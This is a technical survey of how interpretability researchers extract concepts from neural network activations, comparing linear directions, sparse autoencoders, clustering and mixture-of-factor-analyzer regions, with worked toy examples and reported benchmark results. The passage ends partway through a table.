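A CAV requires a linear boundary between the activations of examples that have the concept and those that don't, but training doesn't particularly favor such a boundary. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Its last layer has to let linear boundaries separate the four animals, but it doesn't have to let one separate the striped animals, tigers and zebras, from the other two.

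Suppose the activations are at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three. No line can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows, because the midpoint of each pair is (0, 0), which would have to be on both sides of the line. The activations for striped animals are still well apart from those for unstriped ones.

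Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore require only that the concept's examples and counterexamples occupy distinct clusters, and they allow several clusters of each. They measure closeness with a kernel, such as κ(a, a′) = exp(−‖a − a′‖²), which is 1 when two activations coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. The concept density at an activation a is its average closeness to the examples minus its average closeness to the counterexamples. The density is (1 + e⁻⁸)/2 − e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.48 at the tiger corner and −0.48 at the cow corner. The concept activation region is roughly the part of the space where the density is positive. In practice, they draw the boundary with a support vector classifier, which needs to store only some of the examples.

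A curved boundary has no single vector at right angles to it, so the score has to change as well. TCAR is the share of a class's inputs whose activations lie inside the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the true share of each class that had the concept, according to human labels:

| Data | Correlation with TCAR | Correlation with TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
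| heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| photographs of birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The curved classifiers were also substantially more accurate than the linear ones on new examples, which is direct evidence against representing each of these concepts as a single direction. The table is weaker evidence, since TCAR measures how common a concept is in a class and TCAV measures whether the output responds to it. In the toy example, half the cows stand on grass, so TCAR for "grass" among cows is 0.5 for both networks, and changing the later layers would not affect it.

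A single direction in a network's activations is sometimes enough to identify a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a small network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Doctors grade these tumours from 1 to 5. The network wasn't given the grade, but it was given the two scores that determine it. Linear classifiers identified each grade from the network's activations with 90% to 100% accuracy.

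### Concepts that nobody named

Testing a network with named concepts can only show whether it uses the concepts that someone thought to test. A doctor who tests whether the network uses aneurysms will not learn that it relies on a mark left by the camera. Several methods therefore extract candidate concepts from the activations and leave people to name them afterwards.

*CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, describes two earlier methods, ACE and ICE. ACE cuts the pictures of a class into segments, runs each segment through the network and clusters the activations. Each cluster is a concept, so a segment can belong to only one concept. ACE also fills the area around each segment with a constant value, which can distort the activations. ICE factorises the activations at each position in the picture, but it can treat grass at the top and grass at the bottom as different concepts.

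CRAFT uses rectangular crops of images, because many modern networks train on crops anyway, and averages each crop's activations over positions. It factorises these averages into a set of concept vectors and the amount of each concept in each crop. People then work out what a concept means by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. For "chain saw", the concepts seemed to include the engine and the blade, but also jeans and tree trunks. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT can factorise the activations of the pictures that contain it at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the concept's parts.

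Concepts can reveal what a network detected, which a heatmap does not show. For example, one network labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced the label to two concepts, one for dirt and one that resembled ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

### One formula for several methods

These methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write them all as dictionary learning, which approximates each activation by a combination of vectors from a fixed stock. Put the activations of n inputs into a table A, one row per input. The aim is to find U and V such that

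A ≈ UVᵀ

with the smallest total squared error. The k columns of V are the concept vectors, and each row of U holds the amounts, or coefficients, of the k concepts in one input. The methods differ in the restrictions they place on U and V:

- **k-means (ACE):** every row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise 0. Each activation becomes the centre of its cluster.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA):** the columns of V are at right angles to one another, and the coefficients can be positive or negative.
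- **Non-negative matrix factorisation (CRAFT and ICE):** neither U nor V has negative entries, so concepts can add to one another but never cancel out.
- **Sparse autoencoder:** a small network computes U from A, and only a few entries in each row differ from 0.

Clustering activations is therefore a special case of looking for concepts, with exactly one concept per input.

Fel and colleagues compared the three older methods on ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 16,000 pictures per class. They used the layer just before the output in three networks. The results for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, were:

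| Method | Relative error | Share of coefficients equal to 0 | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Lower is better for error and instability. Instability is how much concept vectors extracted from different subsets of the pictures differ, after each vector is paired with the one most similar to it.

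PCA had the lowest error because a theorem guarantees that no other set of k vectors reconstructs the table better. But it finds directions along which the inputs vary, so it can overlook a concept that all of them share, such as a dog's head in pictures of dogs. Non-negative factorisation had almost as low an error and was much more stable, so Fel and colleagues preferred it as a compromise. K-means was the most stable method, which is a point in favour of clustering. The comparison was made before sparse autoencoders became the usual choice and has no figures for them.

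Even concepts that reconstruct the activations well may not affect the output. Grass, for example, may not affect how a network classifies a picture of a St Bernard on a lawn. Fel and colleagues address this by applying heatmap methods such as integrated gradients to the coefficients in U instead of to pixels. Each concept's score then reflects how much the output depends on that concept.

They also used these scores to group inputs by concept. Two pictures end up close together if the same concepts mattered to the network's decision, even if their activations differ. The texture of the peel was the most important concept in about 90% of the pictures that the network labelled "lemon". When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

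### Ten vectors or 1,024 clusters

The main argument against giving each input a single label is that it can require far more labels than there are concepts. Suppose that ten yes-or-no concepts, such as "striped" and "outdoors", occur independently, so an input can have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A clustering needs 1,024 clusters to separate them all, but a dictionary needs only ten vectors if each concept adds its own vector to the activation.

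The four toy pictures are the same argument with two concepts. Start from the horse on the beach, (1, 1, 0), and use (8, 8, 0) for grass and (0, 0, 1) for cow. The cow on grass is then

(1, 1, 0) + (8, 8, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (9, 9, 1)

Two vectors describe all four pictures, while clustering needs four groups. Each additional concept adds one vector to the dictionary but doubles the number of clusters.

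Limited data is also a problem for clustering. With 10,000 inputs, 1,024 clusters would have about ten members each, and a combination of concepts absent from the data would have no cluster. A dictionary with separate vectors for "striped" and "indoors" can describe a striped indoor object even if every striped object in the data was outdoors. Using fewer clusters loses much of the detail. If the ten vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, and each concept occurs in half the inputs, eight clusters that sort inputs by three of the concepts capture 30% of the variance, while eight of the ten vectors capture 80%.

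The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that every combination of concepts occurs. Real concepts are often correlated, and if only 40 of the 1,024 combinations ever occur, 40 clusters are enough. The second is that the inputs are clustered only once. Sorting them ten times, once for each concept, would produce just 20 groups, although ordinary k-means won't find those ten sortings. The third is that the activations add up in the way the dictionary requires. They don't when tigers and zebras are at opposite corners of a square, because no single vector for "striped" leads both from lions to tigers and from cows to zebras. Activations alone may not reveal whether a network stores a combination as a sum of parts or as a separate feature.

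### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders apply the additive idea on a much larger scale. Their users usually start from two hypotheses. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions. The second, superposition, is that a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using directions that are almost at right angles. This works if few concepts are present at once, because they then rarely interfere with one another.

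Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use an autoencoder with two parts. For an activation a, the encoder computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ(a) = ReLU(wᵢ · a + cᵢ)

Because of the ReLU, a feature is either off or has a positive strength. The decoder adds up the features' vectors dᵢ, weighted by their strengths, to reconstruct the activation:

â = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(a) dᵢ

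Training adjusts w, c, d and b to minimise the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(a)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength and the length of its vector, so that most features stay off. The researcher sets λ to balance the two.

The penalty has the side effect of weakening features, sometimes until they disappear. In the toy dictionary, suppose everything is fixed except the strength t of the cow feature on a picture of a cow. The error is (1 − t)² and the penalty is λt, so the best strength is t = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2 the feature has strength 0.9 instead of 1, and with λ = 2 it disappears. The grass vector is much longer, so its best strength at λ = 2 is still 0.91. A strong penalty therefore first removes the concepts that change the activation only slightly, which clustering also misses.

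Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model the company released in March 2024. Earlier work had used much smaller models, and it was unclear whether the method would scale. The team trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active on average for each token (a word or part of a word). The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

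Some features were easy to recognise, such as one that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another that responded to discussions of brain science. A feature for security flaws in code was active both on flawed code and on abstract discussion of such flaws. Many features responded to the same concept in different languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoders had trained only on text. People who look for concepts want this kind of evidence most, because a photograph and a sentence have no surface similarity.

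Templeton and colleagues also changed the strengths of features while the model was running. Changing the features for deception, power-seeking and flattery affected the output in ways that fitted their descriptions. Such tests give evidence that the features tested influence what the model does, which looking at examples cannot provide. But a model that only recognises lies, and does not tell them, could also have a feature for lying, and Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of such a feature.

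Making the dictionary larger brought diminishing returns. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest, but about 65% of its features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. That left it with roughly 12 million live features, against 1 million in the smallest. Rarer concepts got their own features only in larger dictionaries, and even the largest was incomplete. Templeton and colleagues also had no rigorous way to measure whether the features captured the model's computation.

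### Different runs, different dictionaries

A serious objection to sparse autoencoders is that training one twice can produce two different sets of concepts. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds on DINOv2, an image model, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values, between runs. They matched the dictionary vectors from different runs to make the pairs as similar as possible, then averaged the pairs' cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. TopK, a popular type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, scored 0.54.

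Fel and colleagues interpret this to mean that, as a first approximation, half the concepts survived and the other half were new. The average alone doesn't establish that, since it could be the same if every vector had shifted somewhat. But they also give an example in which the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no good counterpart in another. If a researcher had reported that concept as part of the network's reasoning, someone who repeated the work might not have found it.

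Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data determine a unique answer. In one of their examples, an activation has only two possible values, u and v, which are equally common. One explanation has a concept for each value. Another has concept A, which is present three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, and concept B, which is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. This also makes u and v equally common. The explanations differ on which concepts produce v, and only further assumptions, not more data of the same kind, can rule one of them out. Squires and Ravikumar argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind their methods and prove that these lead to a unique answer, especially if people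 plan to edit a model through its concepts.

The archetypal autoencoder adds a geometric restriction. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a dictionary vector can point anywhere, including in directions where there are no activations. Fel and colleagues instead require each vector to be a weighted average of real activations. Using every activation would be too expensive, so they first reduce the data to 32,000 k-means centres. The dictionary is

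D = WC + Λ

where the rows of C are the centres, each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a small correction. This raised the stability score on DINOv2 from 0.54 to 0.93, while the variance explained stayed at about 89%. Two forms of non-negative factorisation were just as stable but explained only 67% and 55%.

Some of this stability may come from the setup. In the published pseudocode, the dictionary starts out as the centres, so runs with the same centres also have the same starting point. A separate test suggests that the method does more than produce consistent results. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether single features could detect each object. On DINOv2 activations, the archetypal version with the correction was right 94% of the time, TopK 81% and k-means 77%. Clustering did poorly on this test, as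 the counting argument predicts, but it provided the anchor points for the archetypal method.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the encoder, which has to calculate all the strengths in one step and often misses the best ones for the current dictionary. The dictionary then learns from these errors. Their method, consistent sparse dictionary learning (ConSDL), removes the encoder and searches for the best strengths separately for each activation. It then recalculates the strengths of the chosen features without the penalty, which corrects the shrinkage in the cow example. It also adds a separate penalty when two features that are active together point in nearly the same direction.

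They first tested the idea on artificial activations built from a known dictionary. With 3,072 true concepts, the concept strengths from an ordinary autoencoder had a correlation of 0.83 with the true strengths. Searching for better strengths with the same dictionary raised this to 0.98. With 12,288 concepts, the autoencoder's dictionary was poor, and the same search raised the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.17. Using the search throughout training recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

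On two image models and two small language models, ConSDL's dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.84 between runs. This was 17.6% higher than the average for six kinds of sparse autoencoder, but only 1.9% higher than the strongest. Agreement in feature strengths improved more, by 13.3% over the strongest. Choi and colleagues did not compare ConSDL with archetypal autoencoders, so we can't tell from their results which of the two remedies works better. ConSDL also takes more computing resources to train, and they have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

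Agreement between runs can be misleading as well. Without the penalty for similar features, ConSDL's dictionaries for one image model scored higher on similarity between runs, 0.85 against 0.78, but 5,564 of the 12,288 vectors were near-duplicates. A method could also return the same wrong dictionary every time. In the artificial tests, dictionaries that agreed more between runs were usually closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.90, but this can't be checked for real networks because their true dictionaries are unknown.

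Even a reproducible dictionary depends on the size the researcher chooses. In one of the image models, a small ConSDL dictionary had a feature for golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large instead had six related features for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shape.

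## The case for grouping activations into regions

When a larger dictionary replaces one feature for golden retrievers with six for fur, tails and muzzles, it doesn't record that the six belong together. Shafran and colleagues argue that directions in general have this problem, because a concept with several dimensions is spread over many vectors and researchers then have to guess which ones belong together. The alternative is to cluster the network's activations instead of its inputs. A concept is then a region of activation space, such as a dense patch of points, a plane, or a centre with some variation around it.

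### Dense patches

Researchers often describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it most. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, point out that this misses anything a layer represents through a combination of neurons, none of which needs to be at its peak. They look for groups of inputs that produce similar values across the whole layer, and call each group a neural activation pattern. The method, which researchers have since used on radio receivers as well as photographs, has four steps:

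1. Run a set of inputs through the network and record the activations of one layer.
2. If each unit produces a grid of values, one for each position in a picture, replace the grid with its average, or with its average and standard deviation. An animal at the top of a picture then counts the same as one at the bottom.
3. Divide each unit's values by the largest absolute value that the unit reaches on any input.
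4. Cluster the results with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for densely packed points. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and it can leave isolated inputs out.

The third step, rescaling, can change the result considerably. If a layer leaves the four toy pictures unchanged, the cow on grass is 1 away from the horse on grass and 11.31 away from the cow on the beach. After rescaling, the distances are 1 and 1.26, so the difference in background no longer far outweighs the difference in animal. Bäuerle and colleagues justify rescaling by noting that later layers can multiply small values by large weights, so the size of a unit's values is a poor guide to its importance.

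The first layer of a network trained on handwritten digits had separate activation patterns for ones that leaned left, leaned right and stood straight. In a late layer of ResNet50 V2, an image classifier, one pattern corresponded to people holding fish. Almost all the training pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding the fish, so the network may have learned to recognize the person instead. Confirming this would require editing the pictures, such as by covering the person, because the pattern shows only that the pictures produce similar activations.

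The patterns also depend on choices unrelated to the network. At one early layer, using averages in step 2 split pictures with artificial white backgrounds into three patterns. Adding the standard deviation put most of these pictures in one pattern. Different samples of inputs can produce different patterns, and a concept missing from the sample has no pattern. Eight machine learning practitioners mostly agreed on what to call the patterns, but Bäuerle and colleagues caution that people can agree on a name that doesn't match what the network detects. They recommend the method for exploring a network rather than measuring it.

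### Lines and planes

Dense patches can't capture a concept whose examples are far apart. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022) instead groups activations that lie in the same subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through zero.

The tigers and zebras from the previous section illustrate the difference. Tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). Tigers are closer to lions than to zebras, so clustering by distance won't put the striped animals together. But tigers and zebras lie on one line through the origin, and lions and cows on another.

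To find such lines, the algorithm tries to rebuild each activation aⱼ from as few of the others as possible:

aⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼaᵢ, with cⱼⱼ = 0

A tiger's activation is −1 times a zebra's, so one coefficient is enough to produce it, while no combination of lions and cows gives a tiger. The algorithm uses the sizes of the coefficients to link activations, then divides the linked activations into clusters with the same kind of eigenvalue calculation that SpRAy uses for heatmaps. PCA then finds the main directions within each cluster. The result depends on where zero is. Adding 5 to every coordinate would move lions to (6, 4) and cows to (4, 6), so they would no longer lie on a common line through zero.

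Vielhaben and colleagues applied the method to each position in a picture separately to map where a concept appears. For the class "basketball", the subspaces corresponded to shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor and walls of the gym. PCA, which finds single directions, split the colourful shirts among several directions and missed the ball. For golden retrievers, which look more alike, PCA did better but still gave the nose two directions. This fits the idea that varied concepts need more than one dimension, although the comparison relies on people judging the maps by eye.

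In a more quantitative test, Vielhaben and colleagues painted over the parts of a picture that belonged to each concept, starting with the most relevant concept. The classifier's accuracy fell faster with their concepts than with those from ACE, which clusters image segments. However, they ranked their own concepts separately for each picture and ACE's only once for each class, which gave their method an advantage. They acknowledge that the test does not separate how well a method finds concepts from how well it ranks them.

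A subspace can still be irrelevant to the output. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, address this for the last layer before the output, where the score for a class is w · a plus a constant. They split the activation a into one part for each concept, plus a remainder outside all of them. Multiplying each part by w gives contributions that add up to the score. They also measure how much of w the concepts cover:

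η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖²

Here w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to every concept. Suppose the only concept is scenery, represented by the plane of the first two picture values. In the background network, w is (1, 0, 0), so η is 1. In the animal network, w is (0.1, 0, 10), so η is about 0.0001. The plane is the same for both networks, but only the background network relies on it.

Vielhaben and colleagues found that subspaces reached a given η with fewer concepts than single directions did. That is partly true by construction, since each subspace can contain several directions. Counting directions instead of concepts would be a fairer comparison.

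### Centres and local variation

Shafran and colleagues use a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s, to combine clusters with subspaces. The model treats each activation x as the result of choosing a region k, choosing a position z within it, and adding noise ε:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The vector μₖ is the region's centre, and the columns of the matrix Wₖ are the directions in which the region spreads out. The entries of z follow a standard bell curve, and ε adds independent noise to each neuron, with variances in a diagonal matrix Ψ. Each region is therefore a stretched cloud of points with covariance

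Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

Training adjusts the centres, the directions, the noise and the frequency πₖ of each region to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. The probability that x came from region k, called the region's responsibility for x, is then

Rₖ(x) = πₖN(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σᵢ πᵢN(x | μᵢ, Cᵢ)

where N is the density of the cloud at x. Because this takes account of a region's shape, an activation need not belong to the nearest centre. Suppose region A has its centre at (0, 0) and W = (4, 0), and region B has its centre at (6, 3) and W = (1, 0). The regions are equally common, and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate. Region A then has a variance of 17 from side to side and 1 up and down, while region B has variances of 2 and 1. The point (5, 0) is 5 away from A's centre and 3.16 away from B's, so k-means would assign it to B. The mixture assigns it to A with a probability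 of 0.95, because points far out along A's long axis are common and points 3 below B's centre are rare.

Once an activation has a region, the best estimate of its position there is

ẑ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

For the point (5, 0), this gives ẑ = 20/17 ≈ 1.18. The local variation Wẑ is (4.71, 0), and the model treats the remaining 0.29 as noise. The activation splits into a centre, μₖ, and an offset from it, Wₖẑ. Rotating the columns of Wₖ among themselves leaves the region unchanged, so only the subspace they span, not any single column, has a definite meaning.

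The offset partly addresses the objection that ten independent concepts need 1,024 clusters. A single region with ten directions can describe many combinations of concepts, whereas ordinary clustering would have to merge those combinations or give each its own cluster.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these mixtures on activations from two language models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's smaller Gemma-2-2B. They used two layers of each model, about one third and two thirds of the way through. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. They started each mixture from k-means centres and trained it on 100 million activations.

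One region in Llama covered genres of film and fiction. Pushing an activation towards the region's centre made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, and the directions within the region separated fantasy, television and detective stories. Another region covered only the word "National", with one direction for sports leagues and another for committees and congresses.

### Words in Gemma, themes in Llama

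Shafran and colleagues measured the contrast between Gemma's word-based regions and Llama's thematic ones by having a language model read 25 passages from each sampled region. The model labelled each region as narrow, like the one for "National", or broad, like the one for genres. Three people also labelled 29 regions, and all three agreed with the model every time, so the contrast is unlikely to come from careless labelling. Increasing the number of regions made more of them narrow in both Gemma and Llama.

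Nearby activations in Gemma often share a word, while nearby activations in Llama often share a topic. Shafran and colleagues suggest that design differences, such as how the models normalise their activations, may contribute to this contrast. The models also differ in size and training, and comparing only two models can't separate the effects of these differences.

The evidence about variation within regions is weaker. This variation seemed to depend more on meaning as the number of regions grew. But when people labelled directions as reflecting meaning or form, their average agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

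Some concepts also span several regions. In one neighbourhood, separate regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings together made up a broader concept of emotion. Shafran and colleagues compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. Researchers who use regions therefore still have to combine some of them to recover a whole concept, although they can use the distances between centres as a guide.

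### Regions compared with sparse autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues measured how much of each reconstruction people could interpret, using 50 activations for each method. On average, about 75% of the active SAE features were not interpretable from the context, because their published descriptions were unrelated to the text. When each part was weighted by the size of its contribution, 29% of the SAE reconstructions were interpretable, compared with 96% for regions.

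However, the two methods were tested differently. An SAE feature failed if its short description didn't fit, even when the description was at fault. For the offset within a region, annotators could look at the examples themselves and judge whether an activation and its nearest neighbours shared a concept that was weak or absent in the farthest points.

Regions are also usually less precise than sparse autoencoders. At the earlier Gemma layer, the mean squared error was 0.80 with 32,000 regions and 0.59 with a sparse autoencoder, though the regions did better at the earlier Llama layer. Ordinary k-means with the same number of centres had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of the mixtures throughout, so the local directions capture much that the centres alone miss.

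Localisation tasks test whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. Researchers change that part and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. Some tasks concern a place's continent, country or language, and the others the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Supervised mask" is a strong baseline that uses labelled examples to choose neurons, and DAS is the leading supervised method.

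| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Regions | Supervised mask | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
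| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

Regions beat the supervised mask on five of the eight tasks and the sparse autoencoders on all eight. But Shafran and colleagues used smaller mixtures here than those described above, with 25 to 250 regions. They also trained them on the benchmark's own inputs, whereas the sparse autoencoders had been trained on general text.

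It is also unclear how much the division into regions helped. On the tasks about places, which include all five wins over the mask, a single factor analyzer covering the whole space did as well as the mixture. The single analyzer scored only about 35% on the multiple-choice tasks, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that complex information requires regions, but it also had far fewer directions in total. PCA, which also has no regions, came within three points of the mixture on Gemma and beat it on Llama.

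Centres and offsets seem to carry different information. With only the centres, accuracy on the Gemma tasks about places hardly changed, but accuracy on multiple choice fell from 80% to 39%.

For steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its activations, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation part of the way to a region's centre:

f(x) = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

They compared this with adding a multiple of an SAE feature's vector. The models continued the phrase "I think that", and another language model rated how well the text matched the intended concept and how fluent it was. Using centres roughly doubled the median SAE score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, except at the earlier Llama layer. The gain came from a closer match to the concept; the text was slightly less fluent on average. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than either method, as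 did ReFT-r1, a steering method trained on labelled examples.

### Grouping inputs by what drove the decision

Activations that are close together at one layer may have different effects at later layers. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) therefore ran k-means at several layers and described each input by the sequence of clusters its activations fall into. They tested this on a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. In training, 90% of the cat pictures had a red patch and 90% of the dog pictures had a blue one. The network's accuracy was 96.5% on similar pictures but fell to 54% when the patches had random colours, so it had learned to rely on the patches.

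Three paths accounted for 9,997 of 10,000 pictures. One contained 4,526 dogs and 52 cats, but only two of its pictures had a red patch. Nearly all of those 52 cats must therefore have had blue patches, which means that the path grouped pictures by patch rather than by animal. A drawback of the method is that the number of possible paths multiplies with each layer. Four layers with ten clusters each would allow 10,000 paths.

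Strategic cluster graphs, in which Fel and colleagues map pictures by the concepts that drove each decision, join the two approaches more closely. Suppose both toy networks have a layer that passes the pictures on unchanged, and the dictionary contains (8, 8, 0) for grass and (0, 0, 1) for cow. The concepts contribute as follows:

| Picture | Animal network (grass, cow) | Background network (grass, cow) |
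|---|---|---|
| cow on grass | 0.8, 10 | 8, 0 |
| horse on grass | 0.8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| cow on beach | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |
| horse on beach | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The activations at this layer are identical in the two networks, so clustering them would give the same groups for both. Clustering the contributions instead groups the pictures by animal for one network and by scenery for the other.

Fel and colleagues colour each picture on the map by its most important concept. They calculate each concept's prevalence, the share of pictures in which it is the most important, and its reliability, the network's accuracy on those pictures. The graph also helps explain individual mistakes. For example, the network labelled an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape.

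There is less disagreement about how to measure a concept's contribution than a pixel's. Fel and colleagues proved that, for the layer just before the output, integrated gradients and three other methods rank concepts optimally under tests that remove or add concepts one at a time. The groups still depend on the dictionary, since a concept missing from it can't define a group.

### When a simplified model meets new data

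Replacing activations with cluster centres gives a simplified model, which researchers hope will behave like the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether it still does on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small language models on strings of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket still open. It does this with an attention layer, which compares a vector for the current position (the query) with vectors for earlier positions (the keys).

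Friedman and colleagues replaced every query and key with its nearest k-means centre. The simplified model's predictions mostly matched the original's on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, but matched less well on new patterns and deeper nesting. The original model handled new patterns almost perfectly, so someone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the original.

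Keeping only a few main directions caused the same problem. Four dimensions were enough to match nearly all of the original model's predictions on familiar patterns, but not on new ones. The objection therefore applies to some explanations based on directions as well as to those based on clusters.

The clusters mostly corresponded to nesting depth, but some mixed depths that differed by two. A simplified model can therefore preserve whether a bracket's depth is odd or even but lose the exact depth. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even may be enough for easier strings. The clusters also came from training strings, so they had no centre for a twelfth level. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the clusters to more varied data might help, but they doubt it would be enough, because a feature can be important for unusual inputs and account for little of the variation between activations.

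The gap does not always appear. Friedman and colleagues also trained models to complete Java code, then reduced the queries and keys to their main directions. Agreement with the original fell on other programming languages but not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat an earlier word. With one part of the attention mechanism simplified, the model matched the original on 75% of such words in Java and on as few as 61% in other languages. All the models were small, and the experiments simplified only one component at a time.

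A mixture of factor analyzers keeps more of the variation than k-means does, but its training data still determines which variation it keeps. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that it may assign an unfamiliar activation to the nearest region even if that region fits poorly. The reconstruction error is then high, which could at least serve as a warning. Kroeger and Bindschaedler similarly treat an input with a rare cluster path as a sign that the network's output may be unreliable.

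## The case that activations are not enough

Two networks can have identical activations at one layer and use them differently in later layers, as the animal and background networks do when their first layer passes the pictures on unchanged. *activation space interpretability may be doomed* bases a general argument on this kind of difference, distinguishing features of the activations from features of the model.

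Features of the activations help explain the statistical structure of the numbers a layer produces. One way to find them is to look for the shortest description of those numbers in bits. Features of the model are the ones its own computations use. The post suggests finding these by drawing a graph of the whole network, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps compute another, and choosing the features that make the graph simplest. The post claims that methods studying each layer in isolation, such as PCA and sparse autoencoders, will probably find features of the activations.

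### The argument, premise by premise

1. Activations are transformed data. Each one is the result of applying a fixed function to an input.
2. Data contain more structure than a network can use. Text and photographs reflect countless statistical relationships in the world, and a network of finite size can learn to exploit only some of them.
3. Some of the unused structure survives in the activations.
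4. Which structure matters depends on what later layers do, and the activations of one layer don't contain that information.

It follows that a decomposition of the activations may describe the data instead of the network. The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is a matter of degree, because a layer can also discard information the network doesn't need. For example, the background network's one-neuron layer keeps no information about the animal.

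There is some evidence that real language models keep structure they don't use. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a direction along which activations vary a lot, although replacing the values along it at tokens after the first barely changes the output. An ordinary sparse autoencoder devotes features to this direction because it has to reconstruct the activations. End-to-end autoencoders, which learn to preserve the network's output instead, devote fewer. But the pure end-to-end version gives different results in different training runs, and it can preserve the output through different computations from the original network's. Experiments on untrained networks are another way to measure how much structure comes from the data alone.

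### A curve, four shapes and a square

In the post's simplest example, a network takes two numbers, x and y, and the data always fall on a complicated curve. Suppose the curve is y = x² and the network computes 3x + y. A plot of the activations in a layer that only rotates the inputs will show a parabola, and a sparse autoencoder may assign a separate feature to each stretch of it. But the weights don't encode the parabola, and the network applies the same formula to points off the curve, such as (1, 3), for which it outputs 6.

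Even if a network uses a curve, it may divide the curve differently from the autoencoder. In the post's hypothetical example, an autoencoder splits a curve into 500 short segments, while the network uses 100 directions, which are more precise at the parts that matter for later layers.

The next example has four objects: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Let the activation have four values, for red, blue, square and circle, so that the red square is (1, 0, 1, 0). A dictionary of four vectors can describe the objects in two ways:

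| Dictionary | Active features per object | Sparsity penalty per object |
|---|---|---|
| red, blue, square, circle | 2 | 2λ |
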